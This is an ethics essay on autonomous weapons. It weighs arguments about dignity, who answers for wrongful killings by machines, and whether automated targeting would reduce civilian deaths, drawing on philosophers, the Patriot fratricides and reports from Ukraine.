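Targets of autonomous weapons might also lose the chance that an enemy will spare them. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a badly damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns uses the story to argue that an attack normally has to be lawful and a person must also judge it warranted in that case. An autonomous weapon removes the second requirement. Heyns admits that most targets have no real chance to appeal to anyone's humanity, but he thinks people need to be able to hope for one.

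Engineers could try to build in restraint with a rule against firing on any aircraft too damaged to fight. If the software could apply it, the rule would spare every such bomber, while Stigler spared one. Heyns could fairly reply that a rule isn't mercy, because mercy means holding back when no rule requires it. The difference probably wouldn't matter to the bomber's crew, but other people would die because no programmer had thought to write a rule that protected them.

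A soldier who is free to spare an enemy out of pity can also shoot a prisoner out of revenge. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that robots could become "unbiased engines of legal purpose" and so perfect the rule of law. He sees a soldier's freedom to depart from the rules as a defect. Whether human discretion saves more people than it kills is an empirical question. Even if it kills more, a soldier facing a drone without a radio link has nobody to plead with, and that is a real loss. But a soldier under artillery fire is in nearly the same position, and few people think this makes artillery impermissible.

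### The person who launches the weapon

Sparrow raises the most serious objection to his own argument. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates doesn't know whom she will kill. If she can still have a relationship of respect with those people, then apparently so can an officer who launches an autonomous drone. The drone would then be her tool, and the reasons for the killing would be hers.

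One answer is that a sufficiently complex machine comes between the officer's intention and the death. Sparrow observes that advocates of autonomous weapons make this answer more plausible when they praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions on its own. But he suspects that it requires a richer kind of autonomy than many of these weapons have, and he doesn't base his argument on it.

Heyns also concedes that human deliberation need not come before every shot, as long as it comes somewhere in the process that leads to an attack. If commanders send a weapon to a place without civilians, or give it one particular face to look for, he thinks a person has already made much of the decision. He wants to ban weapons beyond meaningful human control, a narrower class than autonomous weapons as defined here. An order covering one closely watched square kilometre for ten minutes might satisfy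 him, while an order covering 100 square kilometres for a day almost certainly wouldn't. The claim that no person weighs the decision is therefore true of only some launches.

Sparrow's own solution is to grant that the officer does the killing and to ask what she expresses by her choice of weapon. Social convention partly settles what counts as respect, as it does with the treatment of corpses. He cites an American survey that found strong hostility to such weapons, and infers that most people regard sending a robot to kill someone as deeply disrespectful. He concludes that the officer does have a relationship with her victims, but that it is disrespectful.

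The inference is weak, because people may dislike these weapons for other reasons, such as a fear that they will malfunction. And if convention makes the killing disrespectful, a change in convention could make it respectful. Sparrow concedes in a note that his objection will no longer hold if people get used to killer robots, as they got used to artillery and submarines, though he expects the outrage to grow. Because his version of the objection depends on public attitudes, no improvement in the technology would answer it.

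### If a machine could weigh reasons

Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons cannot grasp what a person's life is worth, because they are not alive themselves. Nobody disputes that this is beyond a drone that compares shapes with stored pictures. Whether it is beyond every possible machine depends on what grasping the worth of a life involves.

It could mean taking account of the relevant facts, weighing them properly and acting on the result. Nothing obviously prevents a machine from doing this. Chatbots can already set out the considerations for and against an attack, although that doesn't prove that those considerations determine what the system does. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, imagines a weapon that does everything it can to avoid killing, even at great risk of its own destruction, and kills only to protect people. He suggests that critics such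 as Heyns would still object because the machine isn't conscious, so it cannot feel the seriousness of what it does and nobody has to live with the decision.

If careful weighing is enough to make a killing permissible, a future machine might manage it, and the objection applies only to machines that can't. If feeling is necessary, the objector needs to explain why a feeling that doesn't change who dies would make a killing permissible, because a veteran who has gone numb but still spares everyone he should doesn't seem to commit murder when he kills.

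The best answer is probably that only a being with a life of its own can recognise what it takes from someone else, and that people owe each other this recognition even in war. Heyns hints at this when he says that machines lack "morality and mortality". Haiden is not persuaded that killing without such recognition always violates dignity, and argues that people must first settle how to express respect for conscious life. Both sides can agree that today's drones don't weigh reasons for or against killing, and that some commanders leave open who will be killed. They still disagree about whether a permissible killing requires a human mind or only a justified result.

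### A machine that spares eight civilians

Suppose 40 enemy fighters hold a town where 1,000 civilians live. The army can send soldiers, who will kill all the fighters and 12 civilians, or autonomous drones, which will kill all the fighters and four civilians. Assume that the army knows these figures and that nothing else differs, leaving aside whether real machines are that accurate.

Someone who treats dignity as absolute must send the soldiers and accept that eight more civilians die so that people make the decisions. Heyns openly accepts this kind of trade-off. He argues that the law protects "dignified life" and not "bare life", so the number of survivors isn't enough to decide the question. But the eight lose both their lives and their dignity, and the human decision behind their deaths may be a frightened soldier's mistake. Heyns also warns that if machines do the killing for generations,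 people will have less incentive to prevent wars. If he is right, using the drones could lead to far more than eight deaths in the long run, but that forecast also depends on evidence.

A better reply is that we don't have to choose between the two. Software that good could lock a soldier's weapon whenever it detected a civilian, and leave every decision to fire to the soldier. Automation bias would do less harm here, since a soldier who trusted the lock too much would shoot less often. Suppose this brought civilian deaths down to six. Insisting on a human decision would then lead to two extra deaths instead of eight, which is much easier to defend, though two people would still die because of the principle.

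Purves and colleagues could agree to send the drones, but they would have to say how strong their objection is. If saving one civilian is enough to outweigh it, the objection matters only when machines and soldiers do about equally well. If it takes five, they must explain why an army should let four civilians die to ensure that the killers have the right reasons.

Defenders of the drones also have to accept an uncomfortable conclusion, that if both methods would kill 12 civilians, nothing is lost by using the machines and the army may choose on cost alone. They still have to justify the four deaths, too. Sparrow argues that an army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. He thinks comparing totals makes sense only if the number of deaths is all that matters.

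Defenders can also argue from the risk to each civilian instead of comparing total deaths. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend killer robots within just war theory, which does not simply add up lives. In the town, assuming all civilians face the same risk, each has a 1.2% chance of dying if the army sends soldiers and a 0.4% chance if it sends drones. Each therefore has a personal reason to prefer the drones. In reply to a similar argument, Sparrow says that people who must choose between two threats haven't freely consented to either. He is right about consent, and the civilians' preference cannot justify attacking the town. But if the attack is justified on other grounds, their preference is still a strong reason to send the drones.

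## Responsibility and who answers for a wrongful killing

Even the more accurate drones in that town kill four civilians, and the families would want someone to answer for it. If a soldier had shot them, the families would at least know who made the decision. Many critics of autonomous weapons think that nobody can answer for a killing when a machine makes the decision, and that this is reason enough not to use such weapons.

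In a hypothetical test case, an officer releases a drone over an enemy trench line for two hours, with orders to attack soldiers but nobody who surrenders. The order is lawful, no civilians live nearby, and the drone has passed its tests, which included hundreds of staged surrenders. At dawn, five enemy soldiers climb out with their hands up. Snow fell overnight, and the low sun casts the shadows of their arms across it. The software classifies the shadows as rifles, and the drone kills all five. The testers had tried surrenders in snow and in low sun, but never both together, and nobody had reason to expect the combination to cause trouble.

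### Three candidates for blame

Sparrow (2007) makes the best-known version of the critics' argument in *Killer Robots*. He argues that an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, above all the deaths of civilians. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin". The victims' relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why, and the rules of war can hardly restrain anyone if nobody knows whom to prosecute. Sparrow considers whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible, and rules out each.

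The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes picks the wrong target, the army took on that risk by using it. And a weapon that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, on the grounds that she accepts the risk of error when she launches the weapon, just as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this may be adequate for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chose its own targets, the officer's orders would influence the choice without determining it, so it would be unfair to punish her for it.

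Holding the machine responsible makes sense only if punishing it does, and punishment requires something that can suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but the victims' relatives would have no reason to see this as punishment unless the robot suffered. A robot that suffered as people do would count as a moral person, and sending it to die would be no better than sending a human soldier.

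Sparrow concludes that using a weapon that decides for itself whether to kill is unfair either to its victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the commanding officer, if she is blamed for a choice she didn't control. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to act outside a commander's control but doesn't understand enough to be held responsible.

In his own example, the robot bombs surrendering soldiers deliberately rather than by mistake, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He grants that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to long-range artillery. By that standard, the officer probably remains responsible for the drone in the snow, which only compares shapes with what it learned from pictures. His argument is about machines that act for reasons of their own, but people might be responsible even for what those machines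 do. He allows in a note that the robot's "reasons" could come from goals its programmers gave it, such as preserving friendly forces or attacking enemy morale. Engineers who gave a weapon those goals without a firm rule against killing prisoners would look negligent.

### Machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes an earlier argument that fits the trench case better, though it is not mainly about weapons. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer transfers control of a machine to its operator by describing in the manual what the machine will do. If the machine then behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. But no manufacturer can describe in a manual what a machine will do if it keeps learning after it leaves the factory. This creates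 a responsibility gap, in which a machine does wrongful harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own pictures which terrain is easy to cross, and then falls into a hole. The operator gave no such command. The programmer wrote sound software, but it learned the wrong thing from images that didn't exist when he wrote it. Better engineering can't remove all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. The trench drone may have done all its learning before launch, but its engineers are in a similar position, because they can't inspect its neural network and predict how it will interpret shadows on snow.

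Sparrow wants armies to give up such machines. Matthias thinks society can't do without them and that morality and law will have to adapt. He points out that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

### What the officer controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, discusses a case much like the trench and argues that the officer controlled the risk that surrendering soldiers would be killed. On his definition, she controls an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations when she gives a certain order, and in none when she doesn't. The risk meets this definition because soldiers in that trench face it whenever she launches the drone and never when she keeps it on the ground. She didn't control the five deaths themselves, because on most mornings the same order would have killed nobody who was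 surrendering.

Matthias had dismissed this kind of statistical control because knowing how often lifts work well doesn't guarantee that any one lift will. But people often answer for risks they chose to take, even when they didn't choose the victim, as when a driver speeds past a school and hits a child.

But that driver is to blame because the risk was unreasonable. The officer, who lawfully launched a tested weapon, is more like a careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van. Few people would call the careful driver guilty, but they would expect him to stop, explain what happened and face the parents. Himmelreich likewise thinks responsibility can consist of a duty to explain and perhaps apologise, without blame. Wood (2024) similarly argues that in almost all cases someone is obviously responsible for deciding to deploy a weapon and for what follows. These replies identify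 someone who must answer for the five deaths, but not someone who is guilty of them.

It is also debatable whether the drone took anyone's guilt away. Himmelreich counts a case as a responsibility gap only if a person who did the same thing would have been responsible. If a sentry dazzled by sun on snow made an honest and reasonable mistake, nobody would be to blame for his shots either. There is a gap when software makes a mistake that no careful person would make. The shadows are probably an example, since a sentry who saw them would normally see the hands too.

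### What a court could do

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) asks whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the robot would end up in court. In the trench case, probably none of them would. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and some courts accept recklessness, but the officer did not know that the drone would attack men who were surrendering. If she had known about the shadows and launched the drone to exploit them, she would be as guilty as if she had used a rifle. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that courts have long dealt with people who get others to kill for them.

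The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't make the drone's commander liable. Under this doctrine, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if she had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. The drone can't form a criminal intent, so it committed no crime for her to prevent. Even if a new law treated the drone as a subordinate, she had no reason to know about the shadows.

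The excuse works only once for each pattern. If a general reads the report on the five deaths and sends the same drones out on the next snowy morning, he knows what may happen, and a prosecutor could argue that he was reckless himself. But there may be thousands of patterns that nobody has found yet.

Legislators could close the legal gap, for example by making it a crime to field a weapon without adequate testing, or by holding the officer liable regardless of what she knew. The second law would close the legal gap without making her morally guilty, so the moral gap would remain.

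### Spreading the blame

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would divide responsibility for an autonomous weapon among its developers, the officers who use it and their civilian superiors, according to what each contributed. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a single culprit. Armies already divide responsibility in this way among people at different levels, each of whom limits what those below may do.

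Dividing the blame works well when several people were each a little careless. If a tester skipped the snow trials to meet a deadline, an official approved the weapon without reading the results, and the officer ignored a warning about the weather, each deserves part of the blame, although no single lapse would have killed anyone. In the trench example, however, all three did their jobs properly, so there is no blame to divide.

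Someone can accept that responsibility is shared and still reject the weapons. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, treats responsibility for them as collective but still wants to prohibit weapons with no human in or on the loop.

### How often a weapon may fail

Simpson and Müller draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, like handing car keys to a learner and walking away, and they say the same reasoning applies to those who send out nearly autonomous robots. But a drone that has passed proper tests is more like a licensed driver, so Simpson and Müller need another account of responsibility for when it fails.

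They find one in engineering. Engineers build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, called its tolerance level, which depends on how bad a collapse would be and who would suffer. If a bridge marked for 5 tons collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

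For weapons, governments would set the required reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the permitted conditions of use. Anyone who failed in their duty would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Some people would still die even if everyone did their duty, and Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame for those deaths. They therefore narrow the gap rather than close it, and argue that an army may accept what remains only if the weapon puts non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk is as low as technology allows.

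Their argument is about civilians, so it needs an extra step to cover the five soldiers. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* notes that distinction protects both groups, so the fair comparison is between the risk of surrendering to a drone and the risk of surrendering to human soldiers, who sometimes shoot surrendering men out of fear or anger. If soldiers kill one surrendering group in 200 and drones kill one in 1,000, surrendering to a drone is safer. If the figures are reversed, the drone fails the first condition, however many civilians it spares.

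The five deaths alone don't show which it is. Simpson and Müller compare such drones to a malaria drug that should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, where a single case doesn't prove that anyone failed. If the limit for drones is also one in 1,000, and they have met 3,000 surrendering groups, three attacks on such groups are about what the regulator accepted, while 30 would suggest that someone had failed. Checking this requires a count, but the drones at Bakhmut sent back no video. Without seeing who tried to surrender, an army can't show that its weapons stay within the limit.

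### Accepting the blame in advance

Some philosophers propose that people accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. The designers and the officer would each agree, voluntarily and with full information, to answer for whatever the weapon does, including what nobody could foresee. Supporters call this a moral gambit because people who take it hope the weapon will work as intended but accept the blame if it doesn't.

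If the officer over the trench had made this promise, she would have real duties afterwards. She might have to explain the deaths to the families, resign, or accept the end of her career. Naming such a person may also reassure the public. But promising to take responsibility for the deaths can't make her guilty of them. Punishing her as a war criminal would still be unfair, though less so than if she hadn't agreed. The proposal therefore settles who must answer for the deaths without resolving the question of guilt. It also depends on a free choice, which an officer under orders may not have.

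The proposal's supporters apply it only to non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones the officer would be risking other people's lives. But any commander who orders an artillery barrage also takes that risk. The best defence of the restriction is probably that gunners know roughly how far their shells scatter, while nobody knows in which situations an image-recognition program will fail.

### Making the state pay

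The state is easier to identify than an individual culprit. International law already holds states responsible for violations by their armed forces and requires them to pay compensation. But an honest mistake may not count as a violation, so the five families might receive nothing. A no-fault rule would require the state to pay for everyone its autonomous weapons wrongly killed, even if no one had been negligent.

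Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) raises the concern that victims lose their right to a remedy when decisions are divided among developers, operators and the machine. A claim against the state avoids this, because the family doesn't have to work out which of them failed. Such a claim also fits the drug example, where Simpson and Müller say the company may owe compensation for harm even if it was right to sell the drug. They add that strict legal liability could reduce unjust deaths by giving armies a reason to take more care, although a rich army might budget for the payments instead.

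Even if the relatives are compensated, no one is guilty of the killing, so the moral gap remains. But if the law also required a public inquiry, they would learn how the men died and who sent the drone, which is much of what Sparrow says they deserve.

### A gap or a refusal to look

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary and later called it a tragic mistake. Its inquiry found no violation of law, and in December it announced that it would punish nobody. The military knew which people had chosen the target and fired the missile, so the lack of punishment was not due to a machine having made the decision.

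Autonomous weapons could make such outcomes easier to defend. The trench example assumes that nobody could have foreseen the outcome, but an army could claim this after any failure. To check the claim, an outsider would need the drone's images, the scores its software gave them, the threshold, the software version and the test results. These might show that a tester had seen the software mistake a shadow for a rifle months earlier and let it pass, in which case the supposed gap in responsibility would be ordinary negligence.

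*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI continues a long trend, from artillery to precision weapons, of distancing those who use force from those it harms, without fundamentally changing the moral structure that governs the use of force. Machines could make it easier to find out who was at fault, because investigators can replay a log, while they have to take a frightened soldier's word for what he saw. But attack drones destroy themselves, so the log must be transmitted before the explosion or survive it, and the army must let outsiders read it.

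### Whether every death needs a culprit

Many deaths in war are nobody's fault. A gust may carry a shell onto a medic, or a soldier may fire at a noise in the dark and kill a friend. Sparrow doesn't require a guilty person for every wrongful death, a standard no army could meet with any weapon. He accepts that accidents happen, but objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties they cause.

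The trench drone doesn't fit that description. If drones of its type kill 1,000 soldiers as ordered and five by mistake because of shadows, officers can answer for the 1,000, which leaves about 0.5% of the deaths with no one to answer for them. Sparrow could reply that only wrongful deaths matter, and that no one is to blame for any of the five. But the same is true of deaths from shells that the wind blows off course. His objection is stronger against a machine that spends months in the field on vague orders and keeps learning, because most of its killings could result from choices no one foresaw.

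Armies already cause many deaths that no one answers for, but that doesn't make those deaths acceptable. In cases like Kabul, a government could have done more and chose not to, and a later government might choose differently. A weapon that left nothing to investigate would remove that possibility.

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, notes that the argument treats the gap as a necessary result of using autonomous weapons, unlike worries about their spread or abuse by governments. He disputes this, and he seems to be right about weapons like the trench drone, since testing, records and clear duties can remove most of the gap. A small number of deaths would still be nobody's fault, but it would be strange to send the soldiers into the town, where they would kill 12 civilians instead of four, just so someone might be to blame.

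A weaker requirement than Sparrow's would better serve the respect he demands for the dead. Before an army releases an autonomous weapon, a named person should have to answer for explaining any wrongful death it causes, and investigators should be able to find out whether anyone was at fault. A drone with no radio link and no surviving record fails the second condition even if it never makes a mistake.

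## Accuracy and whether machines would kill fewer innocent people

The town where drones kill four civilians and soldiers kill 12 is invented, and so are its figures. If real machines could do as well, an army that refused to use them would be letting civilians die for a principle. People who think a killing needs a human decision may accept those deaths. For everyone else, whether to allow the machines depends largely on whether they could achieve figures like these.

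### Arkin's case

In 2010, Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He was convinced that machines could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, though not perfectly. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its commander can have it hold fire until the figure is plainly hostile, even if that means losing the robot.

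Robots also feel no fear or anger. They can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that works through walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than anyone could read them. And they need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already believe. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, whose crew may have shot down the Iranian airliner partly for this reason. He adds that robots working alongside soldiers could report the soldiers' crimes, which might deter some crimes.

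Arkin concludes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that there may be a "moral imperative" to use such machines if they would save civilians. He compares this to Human Rights Watch's position on using precision-guided weapons in cities. But he expects machines to outperform soldiers only in narrow, well-defined situations, and "not soon and not easily". He wants armies to use them alongside soldiers, and he supports a moratorium until they meet international standards. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation.

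His argument holds only if much of the harm that soldiers do to innocent people comes from weaknesses that machines don't have. Machines must also recognise lawful targets, and judge when an attack would kill too many civilians, at least as well as soldiers do. Finally, better weapons must not lead armies to attack so much more often that the total harm rises.

### How much harm comes from fear and anger

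Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. When asked whether they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

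The link with anger supports Arkin, but the question about mistreatment covered kicks and broken property, so it can't show how many civilian deaths anger causes. Some deaths have other causes. The school in Minab was on the target list because of an outdated record, and a fearless machine would have relied on the same record. Arkin also lists motives for killing civilians that he considers alien to artificial intelligence, including revenge, punishment and strategic usefulness. But a government can decide to punish a population and send machines to do it, and machines without anger would still carry out that decision.

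Not needing to protect itself gives a machine a real advantage over a soldier at a checkpoint, but a smaller one over the pilot of a remote-controlled drone, who is usually in much less danger. Much of the benefit Arkin expects is therefore available without letting a machine decide whether to kill. He also notes that abuses occur with piloted drones such as the Predator, which suggests that taking people out of danger doesn't remove the causes of wrongful attacks.

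### Telling soldiers from civilians

A man lying still in a field with a rifle beside him may look the same from above whether he is dying, asleep or taking aim. The law protects him only if he is wounded and out of the fight. Someone digging beside a road at night may be clearing a ditch or burying a bomb. A farmer's hoe and a soldier's rifle are both long, thin objects that people carry over their shoulders.

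Better cameras help identify the hoe, but the other cases depend on what people are doing and why. In his criticism of Arkin's proposal, Sparrow distinguishes the difficulty of machine perception from the need for context and reasoning. A patrol might know that local farmers open their ditches after dark because that is when the water comes. It can also wait, shout a warning or send someone to look, which an attack drone with ten minutes of battery left mostly can't.

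The law adds to the difficulty because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about what counts. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which is about civilians who launch cyber operations, points out that the principle of distinction depends on stable lines between civilians and participants. Those lines become unreliable if the same conduct can plausibly count as direct or indirect participation. A woman who brings fighters bread keeps her protection, while one who carries ammunition to their firing position probably loses it, but the two may look the same if each is carrying a covered crate.

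Soldiers get such cases wrong too, but to do better than them, a machine would have to be accurate where there are many civilians, which is harder than a single accuracy figure suggests. Suppose, using invented figures, that software flags 95% of fighters as targets and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. On a stretch of front line with 100 fighters and 20 civilians, it would flag 95 fighters and one civilian. In the town, with 40 fighters and 1,000 civilians, it would flag 38 fighters and 50 civilians. To kill no more than the four civilians in the original example, it could wrongly flag at most 0.4% of the town's civilians.

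Restricting machines to narrow situations, as Arkin proposes, would limit how many civilians they could save. They are most likely to reliably tell civilians from combatants where few civilians are present, such as on the open sea or an evacuated front line. The humanitarian case for them is strongest in towns, but they are also most likely to fail there.

### What a life is worth against a gun

Suppose an enemy gun stands on the roof of an apartment block with 30 people inside. Sensors that see through walls might count them more accurately than any soldier could. But whether destroying the gun would justify killing some of them also depends on what the gun is doing to the attacking army's troops, whether it could be stopped another way, and how heavily a civilian's life should weigh against a military gain.

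A commander could make that judgment beforehand by giving the drone a limit on expected civilian deaths. If the limit is zero, the drone only has to recognise civilians, although it will miss some who are indoors. If the limit is five, the commander has decided that destroying any gun on any roof is worth up to five civilian lives for as long as the order lasts, even after the troops the gun threatened have withdrawn.

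Defenders can fairly reply that human officers have no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military gain either. The usual legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide, so a machine would only have to match such a commander. But reasonable commanders disagree. Testers can check whether software mistook a tractor for a tank, but they have no agreed answers for checking its judgment of how many civilian deaths an attack can justify.

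### The Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft

Automated recognition has failed in combat even with targets much simpler than people. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed the failures of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American units fired on 11 targets. They successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles, but the other two targets were friendly aircraft. The system mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars and a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Three airmen died. Between those two attacks, according to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16.

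Two out of 11 is 18%, which the army considered unacceptable. But 11 cases are too few to establish a general error rate, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The 18% is also the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft. The share of friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down was far smaller, and someone could quote either figure as "the error rate".

Hawley traces the deaths to decisions people made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers didn't fully fix the problem, and the crews' training never covered it. Commanders encouraged "trusting the system without question". Crews practised routines more than judgment, and the army put inexperienced people in key positions. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, likewise attributes the deaths to a mix of human and machine failures.

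Critics of autonomous weapons can point out that the machine misidentified the planes and that the army had been warned, while their opponents can reply that a human supervisor didn't prevent the mistake. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more awareness and control, but according to SpaceNews it still called the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The case can't show whether machines are more accurate than people, because nobody tried to shoot down those nine ballistic missiles under manual control.

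Such misidentifications still happen. Kuwaiti forses shot down three American F-15s in March 2026, and New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) reported that anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet while others suspected a Patriot. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that an American F-16 went down near the strait on 4 December after what US Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Civilians on foot have no equivalent of the transponders that friendly aircraft can carry to identify themselves electronically.

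### Recognition, jamming and deception in Ukraine

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones that steer themselves to the target succeed about 70 to 80% of the time in Ukraine, compared with 10 to 20% for drones that pilots steer all the way. In Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the drone maker Yaroslav Azhnyuk gave a similar preliminary result from one brigade, where the success rate rose from 20% to 80%.

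These figures measure how often a drone reaches the target its pilot selected, not how often the pilot selected the right target. Better steering should reduce stray explosions, but it also makes it deadlier for a pilot to misidentify a target. If the pilot selects a farmer by mistake, a drone that succeeds 75% of the time is five times as likely to hit the farmer as one that succeeds 15% of the time.

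The evidence on identification is less encouraging. Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a human, but that distinguishing a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved". She said part of the problem is that most of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones using such software couldn't adapt to battlefield conditions without human intelligence and fine-tuning.

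More recent accounts describe progress, but the problem isn't solved. A Ukrainian officer says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. Missing a tank doesn't endanger civilians, but if engineers lower the software's detection threshold to catch more tanks, it will generally also mistake more tractors for tanks.

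The same article reports a German company's claim that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. In the demonstration, the program displayed a percentage above each vehicle, lower for more distant ones. This percentage is the program's own score, and it can be treated as the chance of being right only if someone has tested the scores on many vehicles of known identity, in the conditions in which the drone will fly.

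Conditions at the front also keep changing. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which light rain blurred a drone's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before recovering and finding its target, a car. Jamming can cut off the person who would have noticed a mistake, even though the onboard software can still recognise objects. Both armies also try to cause mistakes by using inflatable tanks and fake artillery. After Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in 2025, Russia put tyres and different paint on its aircraft to confuse image-matching software. CSIS says that AI can see through decoys that fool the human eye, but also lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic recognition.

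This contest can harm civilians. If soldiers start moving ammunition in bakery vans, engineers may train the software to attack bakery vans, and it will then also attack some that carry only bread. Human pilots can be tempted to attack any bakery van too, but they can look for a reason to suspect a particular one.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these figures compares how often machines and people attack the wrong target under the same conditions. The known autonomous attacks don't allow that comparison either. At Bakhmut, nobody recorded whom the drones passed over without attacking. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone crashed before it could attack its target, and a test of the recognition software alone wouldn't have counted the three deaths that followed. Meduza notes that some drones from the same campaign failed to explode, and such a test also wouldn't count anyone later harmed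 by picking one up.

An army could gather better evidence without letting a machine kill anyone. It could run targeting software on video from piloted drones, record what the software would have attacked, and compare this with the pilots' choices and with what investigators later found on the ground. It would need many cases with surrendering or wounded soldiers and with civilians carrying tools, and volunteers would have to act out the rarest ones. It should also test pilots who can see the software's warnings, because software that does better than an unaided pilot may still do worse than a pilot who uses it.

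Until someone publishes such results, nobody can know that machines already kill fewer innocent people per attack, or that they never will. There are technical obstacles, but software developers have overcome many similar ones, and Arkin never claimed that machines would reach that point quickly.

### How fewer mistakes can kill more people

Even if machines become more accurate than people, using them could lead to more wrongful attacks if the army strikes more often. Suppose, for illustration, that people misidentify the target in 12 of every 100 strikes and machines in 8. If the army makes 100 strikes either way, switching to machines prevents four wrongful attacks. But if machines are so much cheaper that the army makes 200 strikes, there will be 16 wrongful attacks instead of 12.

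Wrongful attacks equal the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate. Write N for strikes and e for the error rate. Machines reduce the total only if

N(machines) × e(machines) < N(people) × e(people),

which means that

N(machines) / N(people) < e(people) / e(machines).

Total mistaken strikes will increase if the number of strikes grows by more than the ratio of the old error rate to the new one. Here that ratio is 12/8, or 1.5, so the army could go from 100 strikes to 150 without making more mistaken strikes than before. If machines halved the error rate, the number of strikes could double.

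Armies may want far larger increases than that. US forces said they struck ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as they could have before, with people formally approving the strikes. If strikes rose tenfold, an error rate of 12% would have to fall to 1.2% to keep the number of wrongful attacks constant. Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's drone forces "by a factor of 100". If strikes rose as much, the error rate would have to fall to 0.12%. Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross told Gault that with AI, "targets are created at higher speed and higher frequency". That increase may matter more than a modest gain in accuracy.

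The error rate may also rise as strikes increase, because an army with plenty of cheap drones can go after doubtful targets that an army with few missiles would pass up. If machines erred in 8 of the first 100 strikes and in 14 of the next 100, doubling the strikes would raise the number of errors from 8 to 22.

Defenders of the machines can object that the rule counts strikes rather than deaths. Suppose each wrongful attack by people used a bomb that killed three civilians, and each wrongful attack by a machine used a small drone that killed one. Then 100 human strikes would kill 36 civilians and 200 machine strikes would kill 16. Machines would have to carry out 4.5 times as many strikes as people to kill as many civilians. Extra drone strikes might also replace artillery fire, in which case the comparison should include the shells they replaced.

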